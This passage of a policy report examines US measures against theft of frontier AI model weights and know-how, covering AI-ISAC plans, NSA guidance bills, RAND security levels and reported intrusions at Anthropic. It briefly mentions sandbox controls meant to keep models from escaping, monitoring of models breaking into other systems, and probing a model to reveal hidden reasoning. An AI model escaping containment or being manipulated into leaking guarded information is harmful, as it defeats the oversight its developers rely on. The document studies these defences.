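DHS also once offered companies liability protections through a council where they could discuss security with officials and each other. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 to expand information sharing. But the new charter leaves out those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said executives had counted on them to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. AI companies would have the same worry about speaking candidly without them.

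Secrecy rules limit what the government can share through the center. An agency may give a classified tip to a cleared employee at one lab, but anything it sends to the center will reach people at many companies, so officials would probably tell an AI-ISAC less than they would tell a lab in a private briefing. The center would work best for technical details that agencies can declassify quickly, such as the web address in the example. A warning about a particular person would still have to come from the FBI.

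IT-ISAC, the ISAC for technology companies, doubted that AI needed its own center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* took the proposal as a sign that the government valued threat sharing, but argued for using existing centers. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument is still sensible for users of AI, because a bank would rather get an alert from the center it already belongs to than join another. The argument is less convincing for the theft of weights, which concerns a few labs that have similar secrets and probably face the same spies.

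### What the agencies had done by December 2026

DHS doesn't appear to have opened the AI-ISAC by December 2026. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the proposal as "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through". He told reporters that he knew of no timeline and that officials were considering a few options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies had already built.

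Andersen said the government wanted to get the center right so that the industry wouldn't later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group," Cybersecurity Dive reported. By then, another group was already using the name AI-ISAC. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), advertised round-the-clock security intelligence and a webinar with two former DHS officials. The group seems unconnected to the government's plan. The labs also had the Frontier Model Forum, though antitrust worries limited what they shared there.

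In January 2025, six months before the plan, CISA (2025) published a playbook explaining how its industry partners could voluntarily give the agency information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and how the agency would use it. An AI-ISAC would add regular information sharing among the companies.

CISA seemed to be losing influence over AI policy by the fall of 2026. In October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA the task force could stumble when it tried to work with infrastructure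 operators. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, EconoTimes reported.

CISA kept working with the NSA. The two agencies joined the FBI in the September advisory on distillation, and in October they led the writing of voluntary guidance for frontier developers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the guidance urges developers to strengthen their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models. The guidance is meant to keep models from getting out, but some of the same controls, such as limits on outgoing connections, would also hinder a thief.

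CAISI made more progress, mostly with testing. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In May 2026 it announced new agreements to test American companies' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements also provide for research to "advance the state of AI security", which could include protecting labs from theft. But CAISI's leadership was unstable. Chris Fall had just become director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

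### The June 2026 order and the September accord

Trump came closer to giving the plan's aim legal force on 2 June 2026, in the executive order that created the voluntary framework for testing models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it did not assign any agency to help labs keep out spies.

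Several of the tasks concern the government's own networks. Another gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Labs would benefit because they run much of the same software as other organizations. The clearinghouse would not replace an AI-ISAC, though, because a lab can know about a flaw without knowing who is trying to exploit it.

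Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That priority would cover a spy who used AI to hack a lab, but not an employee who just took a copy of the weights.

The order's only terms on insiders and intellectual property apply to models that companies share with the government. A developer can give agencies access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which should limit the risk of sharing an unreleased model.

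The government hadn't published the framework by August, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described some of its reported contents. Agencies would hold submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail. The framework would also limit employees' access to the models, and Fortune took "employees" to include the developer's own staff. That could reduce the insider threat for a month, but a lab may use the model internally for weeks before the review starts, and the order sets no security requirements for that period.

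The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, seems to contain even less about theft. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text calls for four layers of control:

1. Developers monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
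2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

The provisions Mascellino describes do not mention stolen weights or foreign spies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

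The accord could later cover security, because the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. If those standards limited who may copy a model's weights, the outside auditors could check whether the labs complied.

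## Writing security guidance for AI labs: the bills directing the NSA

In December 2025 Congress ordered the NSA to write and publish guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. The AI Action Plan had only recommended that several agencies work with the labs. But the members of Congress who proposed the idea had wanted much more, including deadlines and a study of when the government should help build the most dangerous systems.

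### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 as a single office to lead the agency's work on AI security. Its aims included keeping foreign actors from stealing American AI. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, so its staff can combine what the NSA learns by spying on foreign hackers with what companies see on their own networks.

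Because a director had created the center, a later director could have closed it. In December 2024, Congress gave it a basis in law through section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025. The section directed the center to write guidance against techniques that manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and to promote secure use of AI by defense contractors and the people who run national security systems. It also allowed the director to add other functions.

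Most of this work protects organizations that use AI. The center's first publication, in April 2024, was for defense companies and operators of national security systems that were preparing to run AI built by someone else, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. The publication advised them to isolate the storage that holds a model's weights. Protecting the weights is harder for a lab, because hundreds of its researchers may need to work with them every day.

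### The AI Security Playbook

On 11 June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). His cosponsors were Republican John Moolenaar and Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi led the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

The bill would have required the NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center, to develop an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. The NSA would have had to look for weaknesses in data centers and at AI developers, concentrating on problems that are absent or milder in ordinary computer systems. It would also have had to identify what would help a thief most. The bill listed models and their key components, along with "core insights" about how to train, run and engineer advanced systems.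 Those insights clearly cover the know-how that Biden's term "critical technical artifacts" probably left out.

The playbook's general guidelines and best practices would have had to be unclassified so that companies could read them, while detailed methods and intelligence assessments could have gone in a classified annex.

### What the House bill counted as theft

The bill applied to "covered AI technologies", meaning advanced AI with capabilities that would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. The NSA's director would decide which systems qualified. The sponsors' examples included systems that match or exceed human experts in biological or nuclear matters, hacking, persuasion, research or self-improvement. Both company-built and government-built systems could qualify.

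This definition would have kept the NSA from spending time on chatbots that book restaurants. But a lab can't be sure what a model can do until the model has been trained and tested, and a spy may copy the weights before then. So the director would have had to judge a model partly by what its developer expected it to do.

"Technology theft" covered any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation of these systems or their components, including weights, architectures and core algorithmic insights. The sponsors named four methods:

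- cyberattacks;
- insider threats;
- side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out a secret from physical traces such as a chip's power use;
- exploitation of public interfaces, the connections through which customers use a model.

The last of these would cover distillation through fake accounts. The sponsors included it eight months before Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this.

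The "threat actors" were nation-states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of such theft. Including the second group was sensible because officials often can't prove that a government directed a theft. The NSA could have written advice about a wealthy foreign company without first determining whether the company worked for its government.

### When the government would have to step in

The bill would also have directed the NSA to identify which levels of security, "if any", would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.

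The NSA would have had to say at what point a lab needs the government's help to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. A lab can require two people to approve any copying of its model weights, and it can pay for guards and better hardware, but only the government can grant its engineers security clearances or search intelligence files for a contractor's foreign contacts.

The agency would also have described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI "in a highly secure governmental environment". It would have considered how the project could protect weights, vet staff, control access, counter espionage and respond to emergencies.

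In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AI as capable as humans across many fields. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would notice such a program and might sabotage it. Secrecy would also slow the research, since many researchers couldn't get a security clearance.

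The NSA's study couldn't have settled that argument, because much of the argument is about what China would do. But it would have shown Congress what a secure project requires before a major theft forced a decision, and it would have cost little. The words "if any" also left the NSA free to conclude that companies could manage without the government.

The sponsors added a clause stating that the task of identifying security levels did not "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action". The clause covered only that task, but nothing else in the bill gave the NSA power over labs, so a company could have ignored the playbook.

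### Consultation and deadlines

The NSA would have had to work with prominent AI developers and researchers to write the playbook. The bill required it to interview experts, hold roundtables, visit AI development facilities, and review the industry's own risk management policies. It would also have had to collaborate with a federally funded research center that had studied how to secure AI models from nation-states. RAND, which runs several federally funded research centers, had published a study on securing model weights in 2024.

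The bill would have exempted these meetings from the law on federal advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. The exemption makes sense, because no lab would describe its weakest defenses in public. But it would also have let a few large companies influence the advice without smaller competitors or the public knowing what those companies had asked for.

The NSA would have had 90 days from enactment to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report with an outline of the unfinished sections. The final report would have been due 270 days after enactment. It would have had to include a public version and an unclassified version for companies, and a classified annex would have been optional.

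### Supporters and objections

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that later welcomed NSPM-11, endorsed the House bill the week it was introduced. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "the first step toward hardening lab security", according to MacKenzie in *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*. Carson argued that AI infrastructure becomes a bigger target as the economy and the military come to depend on it. The group also cited research by the company Gladstone AI, which found that fairly cheap attacks could disable a top lab for months and that spies could steal model weights. It added that independent experts estimated the United States was years away from being able to protect weights against a well-resourced state.

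The finding about disabling a lab is alarming, but it was an argument for a different bill, because H.R. 3919 was about theft. It wouldn't have required the NSA to write about attacks that stole nothing, such as a foreign service cutting the power to a data center.

The argument for involving an intelligence agency is that labs can't secure their models alone, as The Cipher Brief argued about unreleased models. Guidance based on what the NSA knows about foreign operations would be more useful than another general checklist.

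One reasonable objection is that a public playbook would show spies which defenses to expect. The sponsors allowed a classified annex for this reason, though most lab employees couldn't read it. Another is that the bill didn't require updates. Labs change their hardware and software constantly, so a playbook that took nine months to write could be partly out of date when it appeared.

The most serious weakness is that even a good playbook wouldn't oblige a company to spend money on security, though it would help a security chief argue for the funding. A lab racing a competitor may know that too many people have access to its model weights and still put off restricting access because that would slow research.

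### The Senate version

Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Mark Kelly (D-Arizona), both members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress), on 19 November 2025. In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly), Kelly argued that defense, science and much of the economy now rely on AI, and said, "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable." Young warned that foreign adversaries were racing to steal advanced systems.

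The senators kept the House bill's definitions of covered technology and theft but dropped the study of a government project, along with the clause about regulation, which was unnecessary without the study. They added sabotage, so the NSA would have had to consider attacks meant to cripple a lab as well as steal from it.

Young and Kelly's best change was to include staff vetting and counterintelligence in the guidance itself. The House bill listed those measures only as features of the hypothetical government project, while its strategies for private labs dealt with "cyber threats". Under Young and Kelly's version, the NSA would have had to advise companies on protecting weights, vetting staff, reducing other insider threats, controlling access to networks and countering espionage.

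The Senate bill also required classified materials for briefing "service providers". The bill didn't define the term, but it could include the cloud company that owns the data center where a lab trains its models, and that company may need the briefing more than the lab does.

The NSA would have had to consult other agencies as appropriate, including CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports. The list didn't include the FBI, although the FBI investigates insiders and would know the most about how foreign services recruit them. The deadlines were longer than in the House version, at 180 days for the progress report and 365 for the final one.

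Kelly's office promised that the guidance would establish "contingency plans", and FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* reported that it would contain backup plans. The bill's text required only strategies to respond to and recover from cyber threats, not plans for particular emergencies.

### What became law

Neither bill passed on its own. A month after Young and Kelly introduced theirs, a shorter provision became law as part of the annual defense act, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of the defense bill.

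Section 6601 amends section 6504, adding guidance against theft to the AI Security Center's functions.

| | H.R. 3919 (June 2025) | S. 3202 (November 2025) | Section 6601 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Technology covered | Advanced AI whose theft would be a grave threat | The same | AI technologies, with no test of capability |
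| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Adversary | States and other well-resourced actors | The same | Nation-state adversaries |
| Staff vetting | Only in the study of a government project | Required in the guidance | Not mentioned |
| Study of a government project | Yes | No | No |
| Work with AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
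| Public version | Required | Required | Not required |
| Updates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Optional |

The most important change was dropping the deadlines. If Congress had enacted the House bill on 18 December 2025, the NSA's progress report would have been due on 18 March 2026 and its final report on 14 September 2026. Under the Senate bill, they would have been due on 16 June and 18 December 2026. Section 6601 requires the NSA to publish the guidance but sets no deadline, so the agency could legally wait until 2030.

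The intelligence committees can still ask the NSA how the work is going, and they control its budget. But without required reports, a committee member has to remember to ask, and the public may never hear the answer.

Dropping the capability test spares the NSA from having to decide whether a half-trained model is dangerous before telling a lab how to guard it. But the broad wording makes the duty easier to satisfy. The law refers to "advanced" AI in places but doesn't define the word, so general advice that would suit a hospital or a bank might be enough.

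Section 6601's narrower focus on nation-states could also be a problem, because the six companies that the government accused of distillation in September 2026 are not states. The NSA can still include distillation in its guidance, since a state could use the same technique, but the law doesn't clearly require it.

Insiders are a bigger omission. The section requires strategies against "cyber threats" from nation-states. That term doesn't cover an engineer who explains a training method to a foreign officer over dinner, even though the lab may lose as much as it would to a hacker who breaks into a server. The general duty to defend against "technology theft" is wide enough to cover the engineer, so the NSA could write about vetting and recruitment. It should, because Young and Kelly had already listed what such advice needs to contain.

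Congress kept some useful provisions. The NSA must identify which parts of AI's supply chain and development would help a hostile state most, or would give it a way to compromise American systems. A lab could use these findings to decide what to protect first. The NSA's director may also provide computing resources for joint security work with companies and researchers.

The NSA's director must publish the guidance, but may do so "at unclassified or classified levels" and decides which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it. A classified document that the NSA showed to three labs might therefore satisfy the law. A smaller developer, or the company that runs a lab's data center, might not know it existed.

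Section 1513 of the same defense act is a stronger measure. It orders the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, and Kraus explains that these will become requirements in the relevant contracts. But the standards are meant to reduce the Pentagon's own risks, so they may not cover the research systems where a lab develops its next model.

### Has the NSA published the guidance?

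The NSA doesn't appear to have published the guidance that section 6601 requires by December 2026. It has published a lot about AI security, and a reader could easily mistake one of these papers for the required guidance.

| Date | Subject | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI systems securely | Developers, providers and system owners |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI that someone else built | National security agencies and defense companies |
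| May 2025 | Protecting the data used to train and run AI | Organizations that build or use AI |
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology, which controls machinery | Industrial operators |
| March 2026 | Risks in the AI supply chain | Organizations that buy or deploy AI |
| April 2026 | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | Organizations that adopt agents |
| September 2026 | Distillation by Chinese companies | AI developers and cloud providers |

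NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* lists the entries up to 2025. The November 2023 guidelines, which the NSA issued with British and other partners, come closest to addressing labs directly. But they cover building systems that resist attacks in general, and they appeared two years before Congress asked for any guidance on theft by states.

The supply chain paper of March 2026 covers a subject that section 6601 also mentions, but from the buyer's point of view. According to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, the paper warns of poisoned data, hidden backdoors in models and weak third-party suppliers. It recommends checking that data and models are intact and keeping a list of every component. These steps help a company avoid installing a tampered model, but they don't identify which parts of a developer's work would most help a hostile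 state, which section 6601 also calls for.

TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* adds that the paper wasn't meant to stand alone and points readers to earlier publications, including the one from April 2024.

On 30 April the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber security agency and others in releasing advice on the careful adoption of AI agents. It also published a paper in 2026 on the protocols that connect models to other software. An agent with access to a company's email can leak a great deal if someone tricks it, and the same is true of a lab's own agents. But both documents are about using AI safely, and neither covers how a lab can keep a foreign intelligence service from recruiting its staff.

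The distillation advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September is the nearest match to the guidance the bills require. It was written for AI companies, it is about theft, and anyone may share it without restriction. It also resembles what the House sponsors had in mind when they mentioned public interfaces. But it covers only one way of copying a model, so it can't count as the complete guidance, which must also address the supply chain and weaknesses unique to advanced AI, and include ways to detect and recover from attacks.

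The October guidance on sandboxes was for frontier developers, the audience Congress had in mind, but its main purpose was to prevent models from escaping rather than to keep out spies.

Since the law allows classified guidance, the NSA may have given a version to a few labs without announcing it. On 8 December the agency mentioned its work with labs, which could include the advice Congress wanted. If so, labs that already deal with the NSA are getting help that the others don't yet have.

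Lotz reports that AI-driven discoveries about encryption had raised concerns at the NSA that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break codes, which gives the agency its own reason to hurry. According to The Straits Times, the rules the NSA was considering included steps to limit how well commercial AI users could find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Those limits wouldn't stop a spy who had the model's weights. To keep spies from getting the weights, a lab needs the kind of security that section 6601 was supposed to describe.

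### A pilot for sharing intelligence

While the guidance was still outstanding, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed new work for the AI Security Center in S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, reported the bill on 20 May 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026).

Section 701 would give the NSA 180 days to start a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with companies that develop or run AI models, or that operate critical infrastructure for them. The intelligence could cover hacking, sabotage, compromised suppliers or attempts to extract a model's abilities to build a foreign one.

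Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign service has stolen a technician's password at a data center where a lab trains its models. The report is classified because it reveals whose messages the NSA can read. NSA analysts could write a less sensitive summary below the report's "tear line", the point that separates such a summary from the rest of a classified report. The summary would name the compromised account but not the source. A lab employee with a clearance could read it, and the lab could have the account shut down that afternoon.

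The NSA could send the same warning to several companies at once. It would have to write procedures for making intelligence usable while protecting sources. These procedures might address the complaint RAND heard in 2025 about information that labs couldn't act on.

Companies in the pilot could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity that exploits access to American AI systems and infrastructure. They would need permission to share it with anyone outside the intelligence agencies and eligible companies. In the example, the lab might need the NSA's approval before telling the data center's operator which account to shut down, unless the operator was also eligible. The NSA should settle such permissions in advance, because a stolen password is most dangerous in the first few hours.

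Information that companies gave the government would be exempt from public records requests, and they would keep trade secret protection for it. That should make them more willing to report an embarrassing break-in. The NSA couldn't use the program to set standards or even best practices for AI development, so the pilot would not substitute for the missing guidance.

The bill's main weakness is that it would cover only companies that supply AI or infrastructure services to the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. A lab that sold to neither could still have model weights worth stealing. The bill forbids the NSA to exclude a company for its political or ideological views, but that wouldn't help a lab that lost its government contracts in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. Congress should also clarify the requirement that an eligible "person" be a United States citizen, which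 is odd for a program aimed at companies.

The pilot overlaps with the partnerships Trump ordered in NSPM-11, but a statute would survive a change of president. The NSA would also have to give the intelligence committees an unclassified report on how well the sharing worked and who took part. The report would be due 90 days before the pilot ended, so it might not arrive until 2030 even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026.

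### A place to test unreleased models

In section 704, the Senate committee proposed a research test-bed at the AI Security Center. University and private researchers could use it at a subsidized price to study AI security. With a developer's consent, they could test its unreleased models in a secure environment. The NSA would then share its findings so the developer could choose to fix the problems.

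A university team might discover, for instance, that a carefully worded series of questions made a new model reveal reasoning its developer meant to hide. Distillers value that reasoning, so the developer would want to know about the weakness before selling access. Outside researchers rarely see a model at that stage. Researchers could also publish their results, except where doing so would reveal classified information or the developer's secrets.

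The test-bed would address misuse as well as theft, since the NSA would also advise developers on how foreign actors might use their models for hacking, weapons or surveillance. A test-bed with its own copy of a model would give thieves another target, but the NSA could avoid that by leaving the weights with the lab and letting researchers query the model through a protected connection.

The Senate Intelligence Committee had already proposed a test-bed in 2025. Its report on that year's bill presented the test-bed as a way to support partnerships with frontier companies, but section 6601 became law without it. The committee seems to have reused old text for its second attempt. Section 704 tells the NSA to draw on resources provided under Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked 16 months earlier. It also renumbers section 6504 as though section 6601 had never changed it.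 If Congress enacted section 704 unedited, the provision requiring the NSA to write guidance against theft, which the agency had yet to do, would refer readers to the rules for the test-bed. The drafting is careless, though lawyers could work out what Congress meant.

### Where the 2027 provisions stand

Neither section had become law by early December 2026. The Senate bill went onto the Senate calendar in May. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, with AI and counterintelligence among its priorities, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026).

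As in 2025, the annual defense bill offered a route into law. On 8 December the House had a text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) that included an intelligence authorization act as Division F. The pilot and the test-bed could become law this way, but the Senate committee's wording is not guaranteed to be enacted. A year earlier, Congress left out the test-bed and reduced the playbook to a duty without a deadline.

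## Judging whether the measures protect AI labs

By December 2026 officials had warned AI labs in public, briefed some of them in private and given several agencies work to do on the labs' behalf. These measures may not make a model harder to steal, and asking the same questions about each one helps in judging whether it does.

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American schemes that push companies to improve their security, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the power grid and payment cards. Schemes worked less well when they were weak in any of four areas: a supervising body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check that companies met them, and penalties for companies that didn't. To judge a counterintelligence measure by the same standards, we can ask who must act, by what date and with what funding, whether outsiders can see the result, and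 whether any lab has to change anything.

| Measure | Who must act | Deadline | Money | Visible result | Must a lab change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes summit, 2023 | Nobody | None | None announced | Five published principles | No |
| FBI outreach | The FBI, under its general duties | None | No published budget for AI labs | Mostly arrests and court cases | No |
| NSM-25, 2024 | ODNI, National Security Council staff and several departments | 90 and 180 days | No new money | None | No |
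| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Defense, DHS, CAISI and intelligence agencies, as a recommendation | None | None | Model tests, but no AI-ISAC | No |
| Section 6601, 2025 | The NSA's director | None | None in the section | No guidance made public | No |

Every answer in the last column is no. Even section 6601, the only one of the five that Congress enacted, requires nothing of companies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to the government. Biden's October 2023 order did impose reporting requirements on the labs, but Trump revoked it.

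None of the five measures set a deadline for a result the public could see. Biden set deadlines for secret work, and Congress ordered the NSA to publish something but set no deadline.

Finding out whether the labs are safer requires examining the labs themselves, because a measure can do badly on this test and still be useful, or do well and produce only paperwork. For example, if an FBI agent quietly persuades a lab to turn down an investor who works for a foreign intelligence service, outsiders see nothing, yet the conversation may protect the lab more than a published handbook would.

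### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes a standard with five levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Each level is named for the attackers a lab at that level should usually be able to stop, and includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the lab should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
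|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; records of who opened what |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider threat program; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
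| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The same government may be behind both level 4 and level 5 attacks. RAND assumed that a leading state could run standard operations more than a hundred times a year but would save its best people and tools for a handful of targets. The security level a lab needs therefore depends on how badly a foreign government wants its models. American intelligence agencies may know this, but the lab can only guess.

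The hardware limit at level 4 can slow theft even after an intruder gets in. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the only line out carries one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, which gives the security team a good chance to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others said it wouldn't work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

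RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Its researchers didn't believe commercial products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and some of the necessary hardware still had to be developed. Level 5 is also commercially difficult because labs earn money by making their models available online, while level 5 calls for isolating the weights wherever customers aren't using them.

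RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" predicts that labs will need help from national security agencies to reach Security Level 5. That level includes protection as strong as the government gives its most sensitive intelligence. It also requires labs to find serious software flaws before foreign hackers do, and the NSA has far more experience doing that than most companies.

The levels are based on expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some believed that the level 3 protections were enough to stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

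### Where the labs stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, puts security at frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is good enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) judged most frontier labs unprepared for the most capable states. The institute had also brought companies together to work out how to reach level 5, and they had written a first draft of a standard.

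Both are judgments about the industry as a whole, so a particular lab could be better or worse protected. The government hasn't published an inspection of any lab that would establish how secure it is.

The companies' own promises also don't establish that the measures work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists the security of model weights among their common components. But in *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch criticized Anthropic's policy for exempting some insiders with access to the systems that process its weights. A hacker who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access, so a lab that can't stop many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

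Anthropic had also promised a higher standard that would protect its weights from states, to take effect once AI could dramatically speed up AI research. The newsletter article *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared that standard to RAND's level 5 and said that without a more detailed plan it amounted to "trust us". The criticism is fair, because some of the protections at that level, such as an isolated data center, take years to prepare, so a lab has to start on them before its model becomes dangerous.

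SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group kept using it regularly, though not for hacking, according to Bloomberg's source. They got in through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they copied the model's weights.

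### What the October 2026 intrusion reached

Six months later, the cybersecurity startup Cathedral told Anthropic that the startup's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, the agents took less than 12 hours and used flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages on Slack.

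Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. The company said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said they had earlier spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software without success.

According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He considered the problem significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

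The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means, and neither is neutral. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done, as Anthropic's bug bounty rules required. Cathedral, which sells security tools to the government, said it had followed good research practice. One of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

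The intrusion is mildly reassuring about the security of model weights, because Cathedral's agents failed against Anthropic's own software, but a foreign service could keep trying for months. The exposure of know-how is more worrying, because some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models. Cathedral also says it opened as little data as possible, so a spy could have taken more than Cathedral read.

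### Protecting know-how as well as weights

A lab that keeps its weights safe can still lose its methods through messages like these.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined five more levels for algorithmic insights, for the same five kinds of attacker. A lab first protects the underlying models and then adds further measures. If it thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights than its insights, it can aim for different levels, for instance level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights.

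The main principle is compartmentalization, or telling people only what they need for their work. One team might know how the lab selects its training data and another how it designs the neural network, so that a single recruited employee couldn't reveal both. The first two levels are mostly good practice that many labs may already follow. The third adds a formal insider threat program and separate networks, and a lab could probably adopt it while still running like an ordinary company.

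Levels 4 and 5 would make the lab a very different place to work. They include shielded rooms that stop electronic signals from leaking out, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Ideas come up at lunch and in code reviews, so protecting them disrupts much more of the working day than protecting model weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the labs to decide which insights are worth protecting.

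### What former officials told Congress in July 2026

Even a lab willing to accept those restrictions would need to know who was trying to steal its research. On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had not kept up with that threat. The committee had called the hearing to examine how well the intelligence agencies could handle new threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks (House Intelligence Committee, *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026).

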